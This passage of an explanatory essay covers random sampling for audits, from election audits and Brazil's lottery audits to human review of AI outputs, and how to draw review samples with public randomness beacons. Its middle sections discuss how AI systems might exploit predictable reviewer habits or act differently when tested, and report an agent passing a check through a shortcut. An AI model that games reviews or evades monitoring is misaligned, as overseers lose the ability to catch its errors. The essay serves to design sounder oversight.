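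The algorithm matters as well as the seed. In *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, Rescorla (2009) studied an older method, in which officials pick a random starting point in a printed table of random numbers and read on from there. An attacker can buy the same table and choose from the precincts it lists least often. Rescorla simulated this attack with a table of 200,000 entries and an attacker who altered 10 of 1,000 precincts.

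| Chance of catching the attacker | Precincts to audit with a truly random draw | Precincts to audit with the table |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 148 | 190 |
| 90% | 205 | 270 |
| 95% | 258 | 340 |
| 99% | 368 | 540 |

A good generator would need far fewer than 200,000 possible seeds to be safe. The table does worse partly because nearby starting points give almost the same sample, so its samples vary much less than the number of starting points suggests. Rescorla concluded that cryptographic generators appear safe even with modest seeds.

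Seed length also determines how many people the public has to trust. In Georgia, each person supplied a single digit. If 19 of the 20 could control their dice and had agreed on their digits before altering the results, the last person's honest roll would leave only ten possible samples, as in the top row of the first table. In Boulder, one honest person among five would leave 1,000. Such a conspiracy is far-fetched at a public event, but Calandrino and colleagues guard against it by asking each participant for 50 digits.

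### Fixing the list, drawing once and letting others check

A good seed does not help if officials can still change the list. Once they know the algorithm has picked position 512, they could renumber the precincts to put a harmless one there. Calandrino and colleagues therefore require everyone to agree on the numbering before the draw and not to change it afterwards.

Officials must also draw only once. In the example with ten altered precincts, a corrupt official has a 35% chance that the first sample misses them all. If he can secretly discard one sample and draw again, his chance rises to 57%, and with ten draws it is 99%. Rivest considered letting each precinct roll its own dice, but worried that local officials would be tempted to keep rolling until they avoided an audit.

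Rolling dice one after another gives the last person a similar opportunity. If he can control his die and has a computer, he can work out which sample each of the ten digits would produce and roll the one that suits him best. Boulder's participants prevented this by rolling privately and showing their results only after everyone had finished. Cryptographic commitments, a digital equivalent of sealed envelopes, serve the same purpose.

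Even honest people can spoil a draw by not mixing properly. In December 1969, the United States held a lottery to set the order in which it would draft young men into the army. Officials put the 366 birthdays into capsules, loaded them month by month and mixed them poorly. Birthdays late in the year tended to come out early. The average draft number was about 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December birthdays, when a fair draw would give about 184 for both. The correlation between the day of the year and the draft number was −0.23. A fair draw would produce a correlation that far from zero less than once in 10,000 times. Millions of people could watch the draw on television, but only a statistical analysis of the published numbers showed how large the bias was.

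A badly designed rule can also bias a draw. *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County's Random Selection Process* (Joseph Lorenzo Hall, 2008) describes an example from California. Alameda County had 1,204 precincts and drew numbered ping-pong balls to choose 12 of them. Staff drew the last three digits of a precinct's number first. If these were between 205 and 999, only one precinct matched and they stopped. If they were lower, two precincts usually matched, such as 0150 and 1150, and staff drew another ball to decide between them. As a result, 409 precincts, or 34%, were half as likely to be chosen as the others.

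Hall did not think a bias of this size was a disaster, but he warned that an obvious remedy would be much worse. If staff drew the digits from left to right and redrew only the ball that made a number impossible, the five precincts from 1200 to 1204 would each be about 67 times as likely to come up as precinct 0150. The correct remedy is to throw out the whole number and start again. If even balls stand for 0 and odd balls for 1 in the first position, staff need fewer than two attempts per precinct on average.

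A member of the public was able to notice Alameda's mistake because the county drew the balls in front of observers. Players of Hot Lotto, an American lottery, could not check its draws in this way. A computer chose the winning numbers, and Eddie Tipton, the head of information security at the association that ran the lottery, had secretly added code that made the numbers predictable on a few dates each year. The winning numbers looked normal. Investigators uncovered the fraud after someone tried to claim a jackpot anonymously, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. If an election official's computer had similar code, observers who repeated the calculation would notice that its sample differed from theirs.

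### Lotteries for audits in Brazil

Election audits show how to make a draw trustworthy but not how much misconduct it prevents, for which Brazil provides better evidence. In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office (CGU) began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It used the same machines as a popular national lottery and announced the results on television, according to *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018). *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015.

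After each lottery, CGU's headquarters randomly chose which local projects to inspect. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. The auditors couldn't choose other projects, so a mayor gained nothing by persuading them to look elsewhere.

A municipality had an average 1.3% chance of being selected for audit in any one lottery. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could not work out these figures in advance, because CGU held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others.

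One rule made the audits partly predictable. After auditing a municipality, CGU left it out of the next 3 to 12 lotteries, depending on the period. Like a reviewer's habit of avoiding repeats, this meant that a mayor who had just been audited knew he was safe for a while. But auditors examined the previous three or four years of spending, so they could still discover later anything he stole in the meantime. A fish vendor in Chile who sells illegal hake on a day without inspectors leaves no such record for them to check later.

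Avis and colleagues tested whether an audit reduces later corruption. Among the municipalities drawn in each lottery, they compared those that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Chance had decided which group each municipality was in, so the groups should otherwise differ little. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, such as rigged contracts and fake receipts, in the municipalities audited before. There was no clear difference in mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork.

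News of an audit also affected other mayors. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station, each additional neighbour with a past audit reduced corruption by 7.5%. There was no such effect without local media. If neighbours' audits also reduced corruption in the comparison group, the 7.9% estimate of the benefit is too low.

Avis and colleagues suggest that a past audit matters, even though the lottery treats everyone alike, because mayors don't know how high the risk is and revise their estimate when an audit happens to them or nearby. Audits also increased the likelihood of a police crackdown or a conviction by about 20%. In the researchers' model, fear of legal punishment explains 72% of the fall in corruption, though this share depends on the model's assumptions.

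Zamboni and Litschig tested the threat of an audit more directly, in an experiment they designed with CGU. In May 2009, CGU drew 120 municipalities by lottery and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This gave the 120 municipalities a 25% annual risk of audit, compared with about 5% elsewhere. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

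By the threshold g/(g + L), raising the audit risk from 5% to 25% should have changed the behaviour of officials whose possible loss was between 3 and 19 times their gain. The mayors knew when the audits would come, but not whether their municipality would be among the 30 audited. Knowing the date helped them little, because the auditors would examine earlier purchases.

The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services, although many patients complained of absent doctors and closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig point out that purchasing leaves a paper trail and officials can go to prison for fraud, whereas absence is hard to prove and a health worker can at most lose her job. A random draw can deter people only if the inspection that follows has consequences. Suppose only one audit in ten leads to punishment. The higher audit risk then raises the chance of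 punishment from 0.5% to 2.5%, and even at 2.5% the loss from punishment must be 39 times the gain from the offense to deter it.

The experiment may overstate the benefit, because officials could have shifted corruption to money that CGU doesn't audit or delayed it until the year ended.

Neither study compared the lottery with audits that officials chose by hand, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from randomness. Puerto Rico offers a rough comparison, since its municipalities know in advance when their audits are due. According to research that Zamboni and Litschig cite, audits there reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run if they came just before an election, but the difference had disappeared by later audits. This would fit with politicians behaving well only when they expect an audit to matter, but the Brazilian and Puerto Rican programmes differ in too many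 other ways to attribute the contrast to predictability.

Later studies disagree about whether audits have consequences for officials below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim (2021) followed the careers of about 275,000 municipal officials and found no visible effect on dismissals or departures, even after auditors found strong evidence of corruption. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, which covers 15 years of audits and 1.1 million members of municipal cabinets, reports that audits interrupt careers. Mayors who could not run for re-election made most of the extra dismissals.

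CGU still audits municipalities, and its *Relatório de Gestão 2025* reports work in 374 of them that year. That total doesn't show how many, if any, CGU chose by lottery.

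## Human-chosen samples of AI outputs: can the pattern be exploited?

Brazil uses lottery machines and Georgia uses dice to choose what to check, so no one person makes the choice. Most people who check AI outputs still choose for themselves, by rule of thumb or by eye. Their choices probably have patterns like those found in laboratory experiments and audits. Whether these patterns do harm depends on who or what could exploit them.

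### How people choose what to check

People are still the main check on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 74% of respondents relied on people to verify outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside a person.

Programmers' habits in reviewing AI outputs are the best documented. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents to write code. One read and approved every line. Others did spot checks, such as checking that the agent hadn't missed an important file, or skimmed the list of new functions and asked about any that looked out of place. Several read the agent's plan instead of its code, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Developers usually had to trust the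 agent when it used a software library they didn't know.

A reviewer who mostly checks what she understands will look least closely where she is least likely to notice a mistake. The interviews may not be typical, since 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. They also date from July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks.

Samir Passi, who worked on that study, also took part in fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the laboratory's team gives agents ordinary laboratory tasks and then examines their outputs and logs. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single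 fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin. The team found the shortcut only by looking at the agent's steps.

Reading the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two American presidents born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to produce a one-line answer. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read them.

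Some people check a fixed number of items. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a chain of AI agents that selects research papers and extracts their results. After finishing the system, its developers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps, which they call a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. Their caution is justified, because even if a random sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence).

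Others choose how closely to review AI outputs based on the stakes. Hom (2026), a vice president at the insurer MetLife who uses AI in audit work, writes in *AI Output* that she gives meeting summaries and early ideas a quick check but always carefully reviews anything that will feed into a key decision or a final audit report.

### Reading only what software flags

At the companies that build the most advanced models, software does nearly all the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions went on to further review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or one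 in every one to two million of all transcripts.

The monitors cover far more transcripts than people do, so these rates do not mean that most faults go unnoticed. But if people read only flagged transcripts, they will never see a kind of fault that the monitors do not recognise. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains such a fault, and a reader would spot it. If staff picked 10 of the 50 transcripts they read each week at random from all transcripts, they would have a 41% chance of finding at least one such fault within a year. Picking all 50 at random would raise the chance to 93%, but would leave no time to read flagged transcripts.

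A company can also reserve human review for one group of cases. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for compromised business accounts and decides most cases automatically. A person reviews only some of the managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business. This review protects customers, but it is not designed to find compromised accounts that the system misses elsewhere. People also label cases to evaluate the system, and this labeling may reveal some of the missed accounts.

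Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* combine targeted review with random sampling. They send outputs to experts when the AI judge has low confidence, and people check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. Auditors use a similar split when they examine the largest payments individually and sample the rest.

A person can read an output and still miss what is wrong with it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors among the outputs that await approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch, much as Duolingo did with false alerts. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and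 limiting how many they handle.

### What a system can see, and what rewards it

A fish vendor in Chile remembers last week's inspection, but a language model often starts a task with only its instructions and the files it can open, so it may have no record of past reviews. Some systems do keep notes between tasks, and ordinary files can serve the same purpose. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study constantly updated a file of standing instructions for his agents. Such a file may show what a reviewer has objected to before, although it contains nothing about the outputs she never opened.

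A full record of a reviewer's choices, where one exists, grows quickly. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 of 1,000 outputs a day and never picks two neighbouring ones. If she picked at random, she would read about 2.5 neighbouring pairs a day, and the chance of two days without any would be less than 1%, so two days of her log would be enough to reveal the habit.

An exploiter would gain little from this habit, however. The output after a reviewed one has no chance of review instead of the usual 5%, but only one output in 20 follows a reviewed one. At low review rates, habits about what to read matter more than habits about when to read. If half the outputs are long and the reviewer is five times as likely to open a short one, short outputs have an 8.3% chance of review and long ones a 1.7% chance. Her habit therefore lowers the chance of review for half of the outputs.

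A record of past checks is useful to an AI system only if the system has a reason to act on it. A model doesn't save money or time when a mistake goes unnoticed, and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed while people use it. The task could give it a reason if the instructions set a target that is easier to reach by cutting corners. Later training could also give it one if developers use the outputs that people approved as examples of good work.

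Most AI systems also lack the freedom to wait for a safe moment, because users decide when to give a model its next task.

### A person who submits AI work

Someone who hands in AI work as his own easily meets all these conditions. He remembers which drafts came back with comments, saves hours by not checking the rest, and can often choose what to submit and when. The evidence from other fields applies most directly to him because his position is much like that of a bookkeeper who knows his auditor.

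Actual failures may be less deliberate. Hom mentions well-known accounting firms that published material containing AI fabrications, including nonexistent sources, that human reviewers had missed. Carelessness would explain these cases as well as exploitation of the reviewers' habits would.

Hom's rule is safe for work she assigns herself, since she judges the stakes. It would be weaker if the person submitting the work decided whether to call it low-stakes, because he would be choosing his own inspection rate.

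Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how often to audit different claims when people may lie about them. Their "agents" are people who claim benefits or credit, not AI systems, but a contractor's claims about AI work have the same structure. Suppose a client pays 1 for a text that the contractor describes as an unchecked AI draft, and 2 for one that he says he has checked himself. A false claim costs him 4 if she audits it. The general rule for the audit rate is:

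audit rate = (payment for the claim − what lying may be worth) / penalty

He earns 1 by admitting that a text is a draft, so lying must not be worth more than 1 to him. The client therefore has to audit (2 − 1)/4, or 25%, of the texts he says he has checked. She doesn't need to audit those he calls drafts, because he gains nothing by calling a checked text a draft. At exactly 25%, he would do equally well by lying. Das and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which people in that position choose whatever hurts the client most, so in practice she should audit slightly more than 25%.

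They also consider a client who adjusts her audit rates after seeing each batch of claims. Under their assumptions, she does no better than if she had fixed the rates in advance. Their online version learns good rates over many rounds when the mix of honest and tempted claimants is unknown and keeps changing.

The theory assumes that each claim has the stated chance of being audited. If the client picks texts by hand, she might audit 40% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. With equal numbers of each, her average is still 25%, but a false claim about a long text is worth 2 − 0.1 × 4, or 1.6, compared with 1 for honesty.

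### A model that reasons about being checked

AI models can behave differently when they judge that someone is testing them, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This makes checks on ordinary use more important, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it. But recognising a test is different from predicting which work a reviewer will sample. A test can contain clues to its purpose, while the work she will read looks like the rest unless something reveals her choice in advance.

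If a model had a reviewer's log, it could probably predict her choices easily. Even a simple counting program like Pearce's can predict most of a person's key presses, and current models can write such a program. The harder questions are whether the model has the log and whether anything leads it to use the log.

Bańka and Chudziak come closest to testing how a model responds to random checks in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026). They simulated a trader and a risk manager, both run by GPT-4.1. The trader supported each proposed deal with up to four structured claims, such as whether its purpose was to reduce risk and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited some proposals at random and compared the claims with the truth. They ran each setting five times, with 200 proposals per run.

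The table shows the results when the risk manager audited 30% of proposals. The third column applies the deterrence threshold, leaving out the small effort of writing the explanation.

| Trader's gain from approval | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter | Approved proposals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

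A 30% audit rate is high enough to deter a calculating trader only in the last row, yet bad approvals were rare in all three rows. With the first row's incentives, they stayed below 1% even without audits. Something other than the threat of an audit must have kept them low, perhaps GPT-4.1's training or the risk manager's rule of rejecting borderline proposals that lacked claims.

Bańka and Chudziak also varied how many claims each audit covered. The rate of bad approvals was 0.6% when the risk manager checked one claim, drawn at random, and 1.0% when it checked all four. They conclude that the prospect of a spot check is enough to discipline the trader. But 26% of the full audits found a problem, and none of the single-claim audits did. If each problem had been one false claim, checking one claim in four at random should have found a problem about 6% or 7% of the time. The spot checks may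 have been unable to detect whatever the full audits were finding. If so, the low rate of bad approvals is weak evidence of deterrence.

The simulation could not show a model exploiting a pattern. A program drew the claims, and each proposal was a separate game, so the trader had no past audits to study.

### Training that rewards what escapes correction

The third route is through training, and it needs no memory, reasoning or intent. Developers adjust a model so that highly rated outputs become more likely. If reviewers correct some errors and treat everything else as acceptable, the errors they miss become more likely too. The team in the biology laboratory was only testing its agents, but if it had trained them on whether the final answer was right, using one fly to represent the group would have received the top score.

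Agarwal and colleagues provide a formula for when this happens. In their game between an AI solver and an AI auditor, let p be the probability of an audit, D the difference in reward between an answer that passes and one that an audit finds wrong, and Ω the extra reward that a persuasive wrong answer earns in ordinary training. Training pushes the solver towards correct answers when pD − Ω is positive, and towards wrong ones when it is negative. The equilibrium audit rate is the point where the two balance:

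p = Ω / D

With Ω = 0.3 and D = 2, the rate is 15%.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average audit rate above 15% is not enough. Suppose half the outputs are long, and a human checker reads 20% of outputs overall but prefers short ones.

| Outputs | Chance of a check | pD − Ω | Errors during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32% | +0.34 | Become rarer |
| Long | 8% | −0.14 | Become more common |

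The model would get worse at long answers without representing the reviewer. It would in effect have adapted to her habit, because that habit determined which errors lost reward.

Her tendency to avoid repeats would matter much less here. Training usually treats each output on its own, so the model's behaviour can depend on length, topic or style, but not on whether she read the previous output. Haphazard selection, which favours certain kinds of item, is therefore a bigger worry than alternation bias. Selecting by eye is especially risky because a reviewer who opens whatever looks wrong will miss errors that look right, and training will then reward them.

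Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as solver and auditor. The solver could write code or decline, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A controlling algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards during training. The researchers counted an attempt that failed the benchmark's tests as a hallucination.

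| Training method | Hallucinations at the end, share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

All the methods started from about 62%, and the 52% reduction compares the first row with the second. Each result comes from a single training run. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the adaptive method produced hallucinations on 57%, compared with 84% for the right-or-wrong rewards, but it declined to answer far more often and solved fewer problems. The experiment supports the idea that changing the rewards can keep both sides honest. It doesn't test the effect of a reviewer's sampling habits, because the AI auditor looked at every attempt and automatic tests scored them all.

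An appendix to the paper proposes a procedure that does involve sampling. The auditor reads every answer and flags those it thinks are wrong. A judge, who could be a person, examines all the flagged answers, plus each unflagged one with a fixed probability. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the solver nor the auditor can see it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor did not flag, the solver and the auditor can both lose reward, so the auditor can't do well simply by flagging nothing.

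The hidden draw also makes it possible to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. The judge also examines a random 10% of the other 900 and finds 3 errors among those 90. Each of those 3 errors represents ten answers, so the estimate is 60 + 30, or 90 errors in 1,000. Counting only the flagged errors would give 60. Treating all 190 examined answers as a fair sample would give an error rate of 33% instead of 9%.

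Random review gives every error some chance of exposure, but training may still reward errors if too few answers are reviewed. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, with Ω = 0.3 and D = 2 as before. If the auditor flagged nothing, the judge would have to examine more than 17.6% of answers at random to push training towards correct ones, since 2 × 0.176 × (0.90 − 0.05) is about 0.3. Examining 10% would be enough only if the auditor's flags also exposed enough errors. Agarwal and colleagues propose the procedure but did not use it in the coding experiment.

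### Inference without a direct test

In all three of these 2026 papers on audits, a formula or program decides what to check. None of them has a person choosing outputs by hand while a model tries to predict those choices. The claim that AI systems can exploit a human reviewer's pattern is therefore an inference from the other cases.

The inference that the pattern can be exploited is strong for people who submit AI work, since they have the same opportunities as vendors and bookkeepers. There are also strong grounds to infer that a model that reasons about checks is able to exploit the pattern, but only weak grounds to infer that it has the opportunity, because nobody has shown how often deployed systems have a usable record of reviews and a reason to use it. It follows from how rewards work that training can teach a model to exploit the pattern, but the size of the effect is unknown.

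Two experiments would help. Researchers could give a model half of a reviewer's log, ask it to forecast the other half, and compare its forecasts with ones based only on how often she reviews each kind of output. They could also train two copies of a small model, one on corrections to outputs that a person picked by hand and the other on corrections to the same number of outputs drawn at random. If hand-picking does harm, the first copy should make more errors in the kinds of output that the person seldom opened. The second experiment would probably reveal more about everyday risk, because hand-picking could do this harm even if no model saw a reviewer's log.

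## Drawing the review sample of AI outputs by a committed random device

A company can keep its reviewer's habits from influencing the sample by drawing it with a short program and a public source of randomness, much as American election officials do when sampling ballots. Suppose a company's AI system writes 1,000 replies to customers a day, and the company wants a person to read 5% of them.

### One day's draw

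The company first publishes the rule, which covers the 5% rate, how the company numbers the replies, where the seed will come from, which program picks the sample, how soon someone must read it, and what happens if a step fails. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a 2019 draft from the US standards agency, advises organisers to put all this in one statement, along with the hashes of the program and of any lists it uses. A hash is a text's fingerprint, computed with a formula such as SHA-256. Publishing the rule first stops people from adjusting it to suit a sample they have already seen. For example, a manager who learns that reply 618 was drawn can't then change the rule to exclude replies like it.

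As each reply goes out, the system logs its number, time and text. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so altering one entry changes every later hash. At 11:00 the company closes the batch, and by 11:30 it publishes the final hash or sends it to an outsider, such as a client. The hash doesn't reveal the customers' messages, but it prevents anyone from editing, deleting or renumbering replies after the draw without detection. It doesn't prove that the log was complete when the batch closed. A reply missing from the log can't be drawn, so the company should compare the number of entries with a separate count, such as its bill for running the model.

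The seed comes only after the batch has closed. At noon the company takes a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh, timestamped random numbers at regular intervals. It then calculates:

seed = hash of (the rule's hash, the log's hash, the beacon's number)

NIST's version combines only the statement's hash and the beacon's number. Adding the log's hash ties the seed to that day's batch. Nobody knows the seed while the system is working, so neither the system nor anyone who submits its work can predict which replies a person will read.

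For each reply i, the program works out a value between 0 and 1 and selects the reply if the value is in the lowest 5%:

value of reply i = SHA-256 of (seed, i) / 2²⁵⁶

select reply i if its value is below 0.05

Programs usually print a SHA-256 hash as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The lowest 5% of hashes are almost exactly those whose first four characters fall between 0000 and 0ccc. A reply whose hash begins 0a31 is therefore in the sample, and one whose hash begins 0d12 is not. As with ballots, anyone with the seed and the number of replies can check the list.

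This rule selects 50 replies a day on average, but the daily count often varies between 37 and 64. If the reviewer has time for only 50, the program can take the 50 lowest values instead. Unlike in the office that promised one random check a week, a fixed quota does no harm here, because the draw happens after the day's work is finished.

The reviewer must then read every selected reply and record a result for each by the deadline. If she skips the long ones, anyone who recalculates the list will see that results are missing. The company can remove her reason to skip by counting an unread reply as a fault, as the Australian auditing standard does with records that an auditor can't check.

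Some exceptions are unavoidable, such as when the beacon fails or a lawyer needs to keep a reply confidential. For each one, the company records what happened, who decided and why. The reviewer may read extra replies at any time if she leaves them out of the estimated error rate. Removing replies is riskier because it changes the promised probabilities, as officers' overrides do at Los Angeles airport.

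Fixing the time of the seed in advance prevents redraws. A beacon that publishes every minute produces 1,440 numbers a day. If a manager wanted to hide 50 bad replies and could choose the number afterwards, about 110 of the 1,440 would give him a sample that contained none of them. NIST therefore recommends noon as the default time and asks users to explain any other choice. Publishing the rule early also prevents redraws, because its hash is part of the seed and someone who had kept the wording private could keep changing the punctuation until he got a sample he liked.

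### Whom people have to trust

The simplest alternative to the beacon is a private generator, such as a spreadsheet's random-number function. It removes the influence of the reviewer's habits as effectively as any other device, and it is good enough if the company's only worry is that a contractor or a model might predict her choices. But outsiders have to trust whoever runs it, because they can't tell whether that person drew one seed or ten.

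Two parties who distrust each other can make a draw together by commit-and-reveal, in which each fixes a choice before learning the other's. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for their car. His method can be shown with small numbers:

1. Bob multiplies two secret primes, 7 and 11, and tells Alice only the product, 77.
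2. Alice secretly picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23.
3. Four numbers below 77 give that remainder. A standard calculation sorts them into two pairs, 10 with 67 and 32 with 45. Bob can't tell which pair Alice's number is in, so he guesses.
4. Alice reveals the 10, and Bob checks that it gives 23. She wins the toss if he guessed wrong.

To switch pairs after hearing the guess, Alice would have to find a number in the other pair, which would let her work out Bob's primes. Factoring 77 is easy, but Blum specified 80-digit primes, and the computers of 1981 could not factor their product.

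In a modern version, the company and its client can each choose a long secret number and exchange hashes of the numbers before the batch closes. After it closes, they reveal the numbers, and the program combines them into the seed. The result is unpredictable if at least one party is honest, but an outsider must still trust that the two didn't collude.

Whoever reveals last can see the sample first and back out. Blum's remedy was a judge who could force both sides to finish. A review rule could instead require someone to read the whole batch if the company fails to reveal its number on time. Without such a penalty, a company could get a redraw whenever it disliked the sample by claiming to have lost a file.

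With a verifiable random function, the reviewer doesn't have to wait for the batch to close. According to the internet research group IRTF, this is a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The reviewer would publish her public key in advance, compute a value from each reply as the system writes it, and select the lowest 5%, so she could read the selected replies before customers do. She can't redraw, because the key determines every value. However, outsiders can check only the values she discloses, so she has to publish one for every reply, including those she didn't select. They also have to trust her to keep the private key secret. A contractor who had it could reword any selected reply, and each new wording would have a 95% chance of avoiding review.

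When the random numbers come from a public beacon, people trust an organisation that has no part in the review. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its goals preventing auditors from biasing their selections and preventing the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance. NIST describes its own beacon as a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each post carries a signature, a timestamp and the hash of the previous post, which makes it hard for even the operator to change an old number unnoticed.

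The University of Colorado's beacon, launched with NIST in 2025, gets its numbers from pairs of entangled photons. Physicists measure the two photons of each pair in separate laboratories, 250,000 times a second. The results match more closely than classical physics allows, which lets the team verify that they are random. A computer then condenses millions of results into 512 bits. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (NIST). At that rate, a company that relied on one attempt a day would see a failure about once a year, so its sampling rule needs a fallback. The beacon also records each step in linked hash chains. The physicist Peter Brown, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), points out that an outsider would have to alter records at several sites at once to change a number undetected.

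A company can also combine two beacons. Under NIST's draft standard, each post contains the hash of a random value that the operator will publish in the next post. The company collects both beacons' posts at noon and the revealed values at 12:01, then hashes them all together. Each operator has to commit to its value before seeing the other's, so a dishonest one can't choose a value that produces a particular sample. It can still refuse to publish the value, just as a party can back out of Blum's coin toss.

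| Device | Whom outsiders must trust | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private generator | Whoever runs it | Secret redraws |
| Commit-and-reveal | At least one participant | A participant can back out |
| Verifiable random function | The keyholder, to keep the key secret | A leaked key reveals the sample |
| One beacon | Its operator | Outages, or an operator who leaks or picks numbers |
| Two beacons combined | At least one operator | Either can withhold a number |

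Most companies that review their own AI outputs could start with a private generator and a dated record of each draw. A beacon takes little more effort and is worth using when a client or regulator has to rely on the result.

### Why not ask a language model to pick?

Language models are poor randomizers, so asking a chatbot for 50 random numbers is a poor substitute for this procedure, though it is easier. Studies of older models found habits like people's, often stronger. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that over 94% of the coin-flip sequences models wrote began with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 repeated a digit only 0.1% of the time, compared with 7.6% for people and the 10% expected by chance.

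Recent models have the same problem. On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin asked each of six systems up to 200 times for six different numbers from 1 to 49 (*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, 2026).

| System | Different sets of six numbers | Share of answers with the most common set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 26.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 30 | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 26.0% |
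| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36 | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 93 | 22.5% |

With fair draws, the chance of any repeated set in 200 answers is about 0.14%. If a reviewer used GPT-5.6 Luna to choose 6 of 49 outputs, a contractor could ask the same model the same question and often get her whole list. The contractor could also hide a bad output at number 42, which never came up in the model's 1,200 numbers. Żatuchin didn't rule out that the companies' servers had stored and reused some answers. That would exaggerate the models' tendency to repeat themselves, but a reused answer is just as predictable for a reviewer's purposes as a newly generated repeat. Żatuchin also runs a firm that sells measurements of what AI systems recommend.

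Much of the bias toward certain numbers comes from the models themselves. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of each number directly instead of sampling answers, so stored replies could not affect the results. He compared 15 openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All 15 spread their choices less evenly after tuning. The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range, and they chose multiples of 10 at most about 12% as often as an even spread would. One small model, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and given the start of its answer, chose 17 with a probability that rounded to 100%.

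Better instructions don't fix a language model's bias when it picks at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its answers when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 52% of the time. Reasoning through a sampling method step by step didn't help much, because the method needs a random number and the model supplies a biased one. Yet GPT-4o could describe the right probabilities almost perfectly when asked directly. A model may therefore help write the sampling rule, as long as something else makes the draw.

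In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran a broader test, asking 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 15 kinds of random number. Ten of the models failed the statistical test for every kind when asked for 1,000 numbers, one per call. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one answer, the best pass rate was 40%. The researchers also asked six models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly among four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%, a much stronger preference than in the balanced answer keys that people make. Zhao, Du and Wang conclude that anyone who needs statistical guarantees should use an external tool.

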